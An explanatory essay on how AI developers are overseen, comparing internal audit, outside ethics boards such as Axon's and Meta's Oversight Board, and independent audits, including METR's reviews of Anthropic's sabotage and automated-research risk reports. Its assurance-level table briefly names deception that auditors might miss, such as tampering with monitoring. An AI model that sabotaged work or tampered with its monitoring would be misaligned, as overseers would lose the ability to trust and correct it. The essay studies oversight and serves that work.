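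Internal auditors could also examine evidence that is too sensitive to share with outsiders. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it worked mainly from the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. An internal auditor could check such answers against the evidence. Outside reviewers would then have to trust an employee, although one with less reason to protect the product than the team that built it. The auditor could also end up deciding which of the reviewers' questions reach the engineers, so reviewers would still need a way to contact the board directly.

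### How far companies have adopted it

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, looked for internal audit in the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. These documents set out how developers plan to manage catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps, and 90% for comprehensive treatment. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The overall scores, which are weighted averages, ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

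Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. External review did better, as the scores of eight companies show:

| Company | Internal audit | External review |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |
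| xAI | 10% | 10% |

The Emirati company G42 earned its 90% score by promising annual external audits of its compliance. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. Anthropic promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they reduced risk. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not an audit of whether it followed its framework as a whole. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit because it stated that its framework falls under the company's usual governance, which includes independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would assess AI risks or only check procedures.

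The scores describe documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. A zero doesn't mean that a company has no internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues say internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Amazon and Meta presumably have auditors for their finances and other operations, but their AI frameworks give those auditors no stated role. Such companies may find the gap easier to close, because they would need to extend an existing team's remit and hire some AI specialists, while a younger developer might have to start from nothing. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must now make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, but they can choose who does it.

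Some of the documents that Stelling and colleagues scored have since changed. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and the new version drops its promise to pause unilaterally, a change the company explained at length. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. The older framework provides for work with outside testers, while in the new one OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework was still in force in September 2026, and OpenAI had said it would revise it after the Hugging Face breach.

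### What a board committee can do with the findings

Internal audit depends on directors who can act on its findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an unusually powerful group of directors, is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee oversees safety and security practices and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. On safety and security matters, the company's own directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

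The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that many other requests for information had also caused delays, and he reported no pushback. OpenAI has given few details of when or why these delays happened, so outsiders can't judge whether the committee caught serious problems or asked for a little more time.

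Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for board-level oversight but 0% for internal audit. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the reports come from OpenAI's leadership. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. The committee therefore seems to have the authority that Schuett's argument requires, but it may lack an independent source of information about the company.

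After the Hugging Face breach, the campaign Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed of earlier incidents, what the committee did in response, and what money, staff and technical access the committee has. The campaign also wanted OpenAI to define "safety and security", since the committee's powers are limited to matters covered by that phrase. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation of the breach.

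Senators from both parties also sent OpenAI questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). In a letter of September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee learned of the breaches, what part it played in the work with independent auditors, and whether the board or the company had rejected any of its recommendations. The letter describes the committee as a body that makes recommendations, which understates its powers under the 2025 agreements. OpenAI contributed to the confusion by not publishing the contract that sets out the committee's right to approve or block the company's actions.

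The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee on the day of Blumenthal's letter. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment may also answer one of the critics' complaints, because Kolter had been the only director to sit solely on the nonprofit's board and the agreements required a second by late October. Christiano brings technical knowledge to the committee, but a part-time director can't do the work of an audit team.

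In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee and two other bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. Schuett's proposed contact point might have given employees an independent place to take such a dispute before anyone lost a job. But internal auditors are employees too, and could offer little protection if the same executives could fire them.

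## The view that companies need outside ethics boards

Members of an outside ethics board usually have jobs elsewhere, so the executives they criticise can't threaten their livelihoods. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier therefore suggest that such a board could hear from whistleblowers, like an internal audit team. But the main argument for ethics boards is more about knowledge and values. Developers face some questions that tests can't answer, and neither engineers nor auditors have any special claim to answer them.

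### Questions without a test

If a company builds a chatbot for teenagers, its employees can measure how often it misses a mention of self-harm, and internal auditors can check that they did so before launch. Those checks don't settle whether the chatbot should act like a friend, or whether it should tell parents what a 15-year-old wrote in confidence. A child psychologist, a school counsellor and some teenagers would know things about these questions that the staff don't. They would probably disagree, and a standing board would give them time to argue and to apply the same reasoning to the next product.

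Schuett and colleagues point out that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and "how fair is fair enough". Engineers in the interview studies asked ethics workers much the same question. AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most, and a more varied group is more likely to think of new risks. Many companies also have ethical principles that are too vague to apply as written. A board could decide, for example, whether releasing an easily misused model is compatible with Google's principle that AI should "be socially beneficial".

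A psychologist on an ethics board may know a lot about teenagers but has no mandate from them, and the company usually picks the psychologist. Schuett and colleagues claim less for ethics boards than some supporters do. They think a board has no function of its own and mostly supports or duplicates what others in the company already do, but they defend it as an extra "layer of defense" for high-stakes decisions. Their view seems right for a job like checking risk management, which internal auditors can probably do better. It is less convincing for deciding how a chatbot should treat a child, because a second committee of employees would not supply the missing point of view.

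### Five design choices

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues described options for designing an ethics board at companies that build the most advanced models. They group the options under five headings and reason about how each would affect a board's ability to reduce risk. Their conclusions are mostly informed judgement because they had only a handful of real boards to learn from.

An outside ethics board could advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, review risk management, interpret the company's principles or protect whistleblowers. A board that oversees releases would deal with staff when they most want to go ahead. One that interprets principles could influence many smaller decisions earlier on, but only if staff take the principles seriously. Helping to assess risks could backfire, because employees may look less carefully if they expect the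 board to catch problems, and a part-time board may have time for only a quick check.

An external ethics board has a contract with the company, and that contract can oblige the company to follow the board's decisions. An internal board is a group of employees, and managers can disband it at will. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, an internal board, played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Outsiders can speak more freely than employees but know the company less well. To learn more about it, an outside member could sit in on a project team's meetings, or engineers could attend the board's.

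Schuett and colleagues expect executives to take senior board members more seriously, which matters most when a board can only advise. Members also need time for the work. Someone who attends two meetings a year can hardly follow a model through training, and will depend on staff to choose what to show them. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure salaries.

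An ethics board that needs a very large majority to act may seldom do so. If only the company can call a meeting, the board can't respond to an emergency. The rule that affects staff most is whether the board's decisions bind the company. Even if they do, the company can break its contract with the board and launch a product the board has rejected, though it would face legal liability. Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to refuse to create a board with binding power, and in 2023 they knew of only one such board, Meta's.

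A company that pays its ethics board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as through a trust that receives several years' money in advance. Board members, like part-time directors, rely on managers for information, and managers may report bad news late or bury it in a long document. Members can request documents and get to know a few employees they trust, though a whistleblower's account may also be biased. Schuett and colleagues think the most objective information is likely to come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms, so an ethics board works better at a company that already uses both.

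### Google, Axon and Meta

The three best-known outside boards differ on most of these points:

| | Google's advisory council | Axon's AI ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Google | Axon's directors chose the first members | Meta chose the first co-chairs, then the other first members jointly with them; the board now selects new ones and trustees appoint them |
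| What it saw | Nothing formally, as it never met | Products and ideas in development | Files on individual cases, plus extra information that Meta agrees to provide |
| Did its decisions bind? | No | No | Yes on individual cases, no on wider policy |
| What became of it | Google ended it in 2019, nine days after announcing it | Nine of its twelve members resigned in 2022, and Axon set up a different council | Still operating, with funding through 2028 |

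Walker (2019) announced Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members included a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a former American diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions. Bryson (2019) recalled in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the members expected to spend a whole day testing a draft policy on face recognition. They would have seen the policy while Google could still change it, an opportunity many in-house ethics workers could not count on.

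The dispute that ended the council was about Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) reported on April 1 that Google employees had written an open letter demanding that the company remove James over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*, thousands of employees supported the letter, and one council member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On April 4, Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council "can't function as we wanted".

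Google's employees thus had far more influence on the council than it had on them. The episode is also a problem for the argument that boards bring in missing values, because someone has to decide whose values to include. A council without conservatives would leave out a large part of the public, but employees objected to having someone they considered hostile to transgender people advise on products that transgender people use. Schuett and colleagues recommend a formation committee with enough time and expertise to choose the first members. Such a committee might have avoided this fight, though probably not the underlying disagreement.

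Axon's ethics board lasted several years and had some success. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They had also insisted that Axon treat communities, not the police, as its ultimate customers, and the company responded by creating a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. This is the departing members' account, but The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) also traces Axon's ban on facial recognition to the board's work.

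The board then spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. Members knew that Axon could go ahead regardless, so they also set out the controls a pilot would need and began a public report. On June 2, days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station armed drones, surrounded by surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places.

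The board's operating principles required Axon to consult it first. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without that consultation. Nine members resigned on June 6, and Axon halted the project. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Smith had argued the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety. He had already imagined such a drone in his 2019 book, where it stops a shooting at a daycare centre.

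After the pause, Axon was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity by April 2023, and in July it bought a Belgian drone maker. In September it told The Markup that the Taser drone was at an early stage and not for sale. The old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. An Axon executive vice president leads the replacement council, which Axon calls independent. The council advises on "a limited number of products per year", and The Markup found no public reports from it.

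Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger protections. Meta pays for it through a trust and can't take the money back. Under the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. However, Meta appoints the trustees.

The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require Meta to give the board the post in each case, along with where it appeared, how Meta's moderators handled it and Meta's reasons. The board can ask for more, but Meta may refuse if it decides that the board doesn't reasonably need the information, or on technical, legal, privacy or safety grounds. Meta has seven days to carry out a ruling on a post. It has 60 days to respond publicly to a policy recommendation, which it may reject. The board doesn't cover WhatsApp or private messages.

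A ruling on one post affects very few of Meta's users, so most of the Oversight Board's influence comes from its recommendations. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, the board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. This is better evidence than a company's word, because the board asks Meta for proof and tracks implementation with its own method. But the percentage gives easy and difficult changes equal weight. For instance, Meta now tells users which rule they broke, but it has not published the data it uses to measure how accurately it enforces its rule against inciting violence. The board also acknowledges that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

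One of the Oversight Board's largest investigations concerned cross-check, a system that gives posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removes them. The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta then greatly reduced the delays that had let harmful posts stay up. The board's co-chairs discussed cross-check again in a statement on October 20 (Oversight Board, 2026). According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), they criticised Meta for mistakenly acting against accounts linked to the American "No Kings" protest movement and to Brazil's president, and asked why cross-check had not covered those accounts. Meta had fixed much of what the board found wrong with cross-check, but the system still missed a case it might have been expected to catch.

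The Oversight Board's binding rulings, which supporters of ethics boards often cite, may be a poor guide to what an AI developer would accept. Restoring a wrongly deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, but delaying a new model could cost its developer a great deal. The Oversight Board also mostly reviews decisions that Meta has already made, whereas a board for the teenage chatbot would be most useful before the launch. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* warns that comparing the Oversight Board to a court wrongly assumes an established legal system around it, with checks and enforcement powers.

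### Boards in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI created a council to advise on how its products affect users' mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. The announcement does not give the council a vote on products or promise that it may publish its advice. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote. The council had eight members at first, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, but OpenAI's page later listed six.

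OpenAI had already consulted some of the experts individually about parental controls for ChatGPT. They helped decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of the messages. The case for ethics boards is most persuasive for questions like these, which also fit easily with what OpenAI wanted to do.

A proposed "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT write erotica, was a harder test for the council. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it the month the council began. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, its members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access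 the feature. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that OpenAI kept working on it anyway, and that the company's age checks at one point mistook about 12% of underage users for adults.

OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the decision to pressure from staff, investors and advisors. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which is close to the council's concern. But the company had continued for weeks after hearing the council's view, and stopped when employees and investors objected as well, so it is hard to say how much the council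 contributed.

Meta's Oversight Board has taken on new work, though it has lost some of its financial security. It can now review some of Meta's decisions to disable accounts, and in June 2026 it found "serious questions" about due process in one ban, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026), a plan by one of the board's co-chairs, offers help to the wider technology industry, with a particular focus on AI and young people. The board's charter doesn't currently let it order Meta or anyone else to change or delay an AI model, and any amendment would need Meta's agreement.

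The Oversight Board's money comes from Meta's earlier promise of at least $30 million a year for three years, reported in The Star's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Unnamed sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* said that Meta had significantly cut the board's funding for 2026, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Referrals of cases had slowed too. In May, Carozza announced extra money to keep the board running through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, but did not give the amount. The trust prevents Meta from punishing the board by taking back money it has already given, but Meta can still weaken the board by giving less next time.

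### Legitimacy without constraint

A common objection is that these boards make companies look responsible without changing how they behave. Respected board members improve a company's reputation. If the board can't block decisions, the company keeps that benefit even when it ignores the board's advice, and it can avoid asking about its most important products. Legislators and customers may also worry less because somebody seems to be watching, which could leave the public worse off than if there were no board.

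Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who worked with Axon's ethics board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up boards to address the harms of their own products was "a very problematic concept". Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, valued its work but thought ethics gives way too easily to commercial pressure unless the law backs it.

Defenders can reply that advice has force if the advisers can embarrass the company. Schuett and colleagues write that a board without legal power can exert pressure, for example by publishing its decisions or through members resigning or threatening to resign. If members' names make a company look responsible, as the objection assumes, members can take that benefit away, which would do more harm to a company that had gained more from it.

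The cases only partly support the idea that a board makes a company look good. Google's council brought it a week of bad publicity. Meta has done better, and its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) presents the board as an "industry-leading model of independent oversight" that regulators increasingly look to. But that reputation took five years of published decisions, some of them against Meta.

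Axon changed several products on its board's advice, so a purely advisory board can influence what a company builds. But the board failed to sway Axon on a product that its chief executive had championed in print. OpenAI's council has a similar record so far. It helped with the wording of messages to parents but could not stop adult mode on its own. Both companies seem to have listened most readily when the advice did not conflict with something their leaders badly wanted, though two companies are a small sample.

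Resignation worked quickly at Axon, which stopped the project the same day, although it was also facing heavy criticism from elsewhere. But members can use this leverage only once, and those who left could no longer see Axon's plans. They issued their critical report of January 2023 as outsiders, and Axon soon had another ethics council it could cite. A threat to resign may therefore give members more influence than resigning, as long as the company believes the threat.

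How much the public learns from an outside board depends on what its members are allowed to say. Axon's board had published annual reports, and the Oversight Board must publish its decisions. The OpenAI council's objections became widely known because a newspaper reported them. Without that report, users would have had little way of knowing that the company's advisers unanimously opposed the feature, and OpenAI could have launched it with the council members' names still on its website.

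There is less evidence that boards make legislators complacent. Former members of Axon's board believed theirs had the opposite effect. They said seeing products early had helped them inform legislators, and that they had got Axon to promote a law on licence plate readers. Meta's hope that regulators will look to its board could be evidence that boards encourage complacency, if the company would prefer a board it funds to a regulator it doesn't fund. None of these cases shows that a board delayed or hastened a law.

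The cases are also unusual, because boards become well known when they collapse or publish a lot, while a company that quietly follows or ignores its advisers leaves researchers little to study. The Oversight Board's statement of October 2026 at least shows that a board can depend on a company's money and still criticise it in public, only five months after receiving more funding, but outsiders have no comparable way to learn which criticisms its members decided not to make.

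## The view that independent auditors should check the company's claims

Members of an ethics board can tell a company that its plan is unwise, but they can do little to verify the facts it gives them. If OpenAI had told its advisers that its age checks worked well, the advisers would have had to trust the company. An external auditor's job is to find out whether such a claim is true.

Brundage and colleagues made a detailed case for this kind of review in January 2026. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing AI developers. The many co-authors, who don't all endorse every claim, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out the audits. These staff have a stake in the idea, but they also have more experience than most people of what developers will show an outsider.

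### Why audit a whole company

Under the proposal, auditors use confidential evidence to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true. They also compare the company's conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Publishing more information would not be enough, because some details have to stay confidential and others mean little to non-experts. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and harm from the way people use AI, such as emotional dependence.

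Most outside testers examine a model much more closely than the company behind it. Brundage and colleagues argue that this invites "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part of a company gives a false picture of the whole. Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot handles talk of self-harm well. A parent who read the report would not learn whether the company had also sold a toy maker a customised version with weaker filters, or whether an engineer had loosened a filter the week after the test. Nor would the parent learn whether the chatbot would carry out a dangerous request it normally refuses if another program broke the task into steps, or whether the servers that store its weights are as secure as the company's public website.

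The proposed audit would therefore cover the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Records of how a company used its chips can reveal a model that nobody mentioned to the auditors. Facts about governance, such as who wrote a safety document and what incentives they faced, help auditors decide how far to trust that document. The Hugging Face breach is fairly good evidence for this broad scope, since an audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed the unreleased model at the centre of the breach.

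Companies can object that such audits would expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already open confidential records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Auditors of AI could work on the company's premises or on laptops it monitors. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

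Careful companies might also gain from an audit. A hospital choosing between two AI systems can't easily check either developer's promises, and a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one while spending less. An audit would help the careful developer show that its claims are true, and would give insurers some basis for setting a price. Brundage and colleagues concede that this commercial pressure may not reach every developer, since some hardly sell to businesses.

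Proponents of independent auditing want private organisations to do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. Public authorities would set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. An internal audit function may be useful to the board, but they don't think it is independent enough to provide assurance about the company's claims by itself.

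### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, since one audit might involve three weeks of testing through an API and another several years of inspections.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can establish | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
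| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems with safeguards removed, records of decisions and past incidents, staff interviews | Whether staff ran the company's tests as described; carelessness; selective use of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
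| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, checks on hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Auditors at AAL-1 accept most of the company's statements, while auditors at AAL-2 base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. An AAL-1 auditor of the chatbot would read the company's figure of 12 failures per thousand conversations and try some conversations of their own. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun part of the company's test, check the release records for signs that someone raised the tolerable failure rate just before launch, and confirm that teenagers are using the same version that the company tested.

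Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. Their near-term goal is AAL-2 for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, companies that had come within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. They don't specify who should undergo AAL-3 or AAL-4, neither of which was feasible when they wrote. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and its most likely use would be to verify an agreement between countries, such as one between the United States and China on basic safety standards.

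One very rough estimate is that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A leading developer could afford any of these, but would probably have more trouble finding qualified auditors. An AAL-2 team needs people who understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and perhaps a biologist who knows about dangerous pathogens, and few organisations employ all of them.

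Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole report. For example, a large accounting firm might work with a small AI testing group. They also propose an accreditation scheme with several grades, and extra training for academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. A small auditor may turn down the riskiest clients for fear of a ruinous lawsuit, so they suggest carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

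These measures seem sensible, but they will take time. Certification can identify competent auditors without increasing their number, and a graduate student who can test a model may not know how to spot misleading meeting minutes. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply would encourage auditors to cut corners.

### Standards that do not exist yet

Auditors also need criteria to check a company against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough, and that existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little of what it must contain. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had faithfully followed a weak policy. Detailed rules could make matters worse if companies learned to satisfy them without becoming safer, or if the technology changed before anyone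 revised them.

Some proponents of independent audits propose keeping the goals of an audit constant while letting the methods change. In the meantime, auditors would draw their criteria from the law, industry practice and the company's own commitments, and experts would supply criteria where those sources provide none. A new oversight body would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Until such a body exists, these proponents hope that customers, investors and insurers will press companies to have credible audits.

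A first standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as who the evaluators are, what access they had and what limits the company placed on publication. This helps readers judge an audit, but the standard doesn't specify how safe a model has to be.

### Governance, models and applications

*Auditing large language models*, an earlier proposal published in 2023 by Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett and colleagues, sorts audits by what the auditor examines. Schuett also made the case for internal audit teams at AI developers.

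"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" describes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines how the developer manages risk and assigns responsibility. A model audit tests the model after its initial training but before release, for qualities such as robustness and truthfulness. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including whether its purpose is lawful and how it affects people over time. Each audit's results inform the others. If a model auditor finds that the model tends to agree with whatever users say, an application auditor knows to look for that tendency in conversations with unhappy teenagers.

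The developer's own staff would have to help with all three. In the case of the chatbot, the auditors would need quite different people:

| Audit | A question about the chatbot | Staff the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Did the people who could stop the launch see the test results? | Executives, risk managers, internal auditors |
| Model | Does the underlying model recognise talk of self-harm in regional dialects? | Researchers who trained and tested it, engineers who can provide unreleased versions |
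| Application | Do teenagers who use it for months become more isolated? | Product managers, customer support, staff who control the usage logs |

The staff in the last row may work for a different company, since many businesses build products on models they did not train. An auditor could then need the cooperation of both firms. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the developer because improving its model benefits every product that uses it. They add that an audit of a business using the model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model itself.

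The layers help to answer a common complaint that auditors check procedures and ignore outcomes. Governance audits are open to this criticism, since a company can hold every required meeting and still release a harmful product. Application audits examine outcomes directly, but they are the hardest of the three. To find out whether the chatbot isolates teenagers, an auditor would need months of data and some idea of how those teenagers would have fared without it. Mökander and colleagues acknowledged that concepts such as truthfulness are hard to measure, and that most of the institutions needed to carry out the audits were missing.

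Brundage and colleagues take the complaint seriously, partly because financial auditing has suffered from the same fault. They want auditors to choose their own tests, to change the scope of an audit if something unexpected turns up, and to attack a system as a determined criminal would. Those powers would make an audit much more than a review of paperwork. They would also make results harder to compare across audits, and allowing such comparisons is one of the main reasons for having standards.

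### The pymetrics audit

An early outside audit with access to a company's code examined pymetrics, an American company that screened job applicants by having them play short computer games. Its software compared their play with that of people who already did the job well. The company said it tested each model for bias before an employer used it, and it paid researchers at Northeastern University to check this claim.

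The test applied the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should.

Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues reported the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They had set out to check whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether the models used race or gender as an input, whether anyone could get around the bias checks, whether the company had safeguards against human error, and whether the assumptions behind its method were sound.

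The researchers had access to pymetrics' source code and internal documentation. Their payment did not depend on the outcome, and the agreement let them publish what they found, although pymetrics could protect confidential information and fix problems before publication. They concluded that the company had implemented its bias test as it claimed and that the models did not take demographic data as inputs.

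The result gave employers a better reason to believe pymetrics than the company's own word. But the audit did not cover whether skill at the games predicts good work, or how disabled applicants fare. Critics such as the sociologist Mona Sloane objected that an audit this narrow could lend credibility to a product whose basic premise nobody had examined. The paper was also less credible because four of its eight authors worked at pymetrics.

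Wilson and colleagues argued that companies will volunteer for audits only if the audits are practical and constructive. That is a fair point, since pymetrics had no obligation to let anyone see its code. But a rejected applicant would probably care less about whether the company had applied the four-fifths rule correctly than about whether the games had anything to do with the job. The company chose the claim to be checked, and the auditors could confirm it without examining the games' relevance to the job.

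### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic and METR divide the work similarly. Anthropic writes a risk report setting out the dangers its models pose and why it considers them acceptable, and METR checks the argument. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues consider this one of the first AAL-1 audits.

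The process is easiest to follow in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines a February 2026 report. The risk is that AI could take over scientific research, including AI research, and greatly speed up dangerous advances. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher there. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

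The review began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential document with more of the evidence. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and finished on April 27. METR chose the claims that the argument depended on and judged, for each one, whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. Because this was still a pilot, Anthropic could veto publication.

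METR found serious weaknesses in the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. Even a unanimous result therefore could not show that the risk was very low. The wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers, since one part referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

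Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote in a May 8 summary that the company had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review on that basis. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though it saw only summaries of those exchanges.

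A careful reader of the public report could have objected to a survey of 16 people, but finding the missing answer required access to the company's records and someone willing to ask about them. METR's broader criticism did not depend on confidential information. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, but METR pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically before full automation, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

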